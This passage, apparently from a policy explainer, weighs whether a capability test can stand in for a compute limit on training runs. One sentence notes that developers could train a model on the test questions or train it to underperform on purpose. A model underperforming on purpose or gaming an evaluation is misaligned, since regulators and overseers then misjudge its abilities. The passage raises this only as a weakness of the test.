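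That result could mean that compute is a poor sign of generality, or that the test favors models trained to reason. None of the four areas directly measures how many facts a model knows, which is where a larger model should have the advantage. Developers could also train a model on the test questions, or train it to do badly on purpose. A regulator can test only a model that already exists, so the test can't replace a limit meant to prevent the training run.
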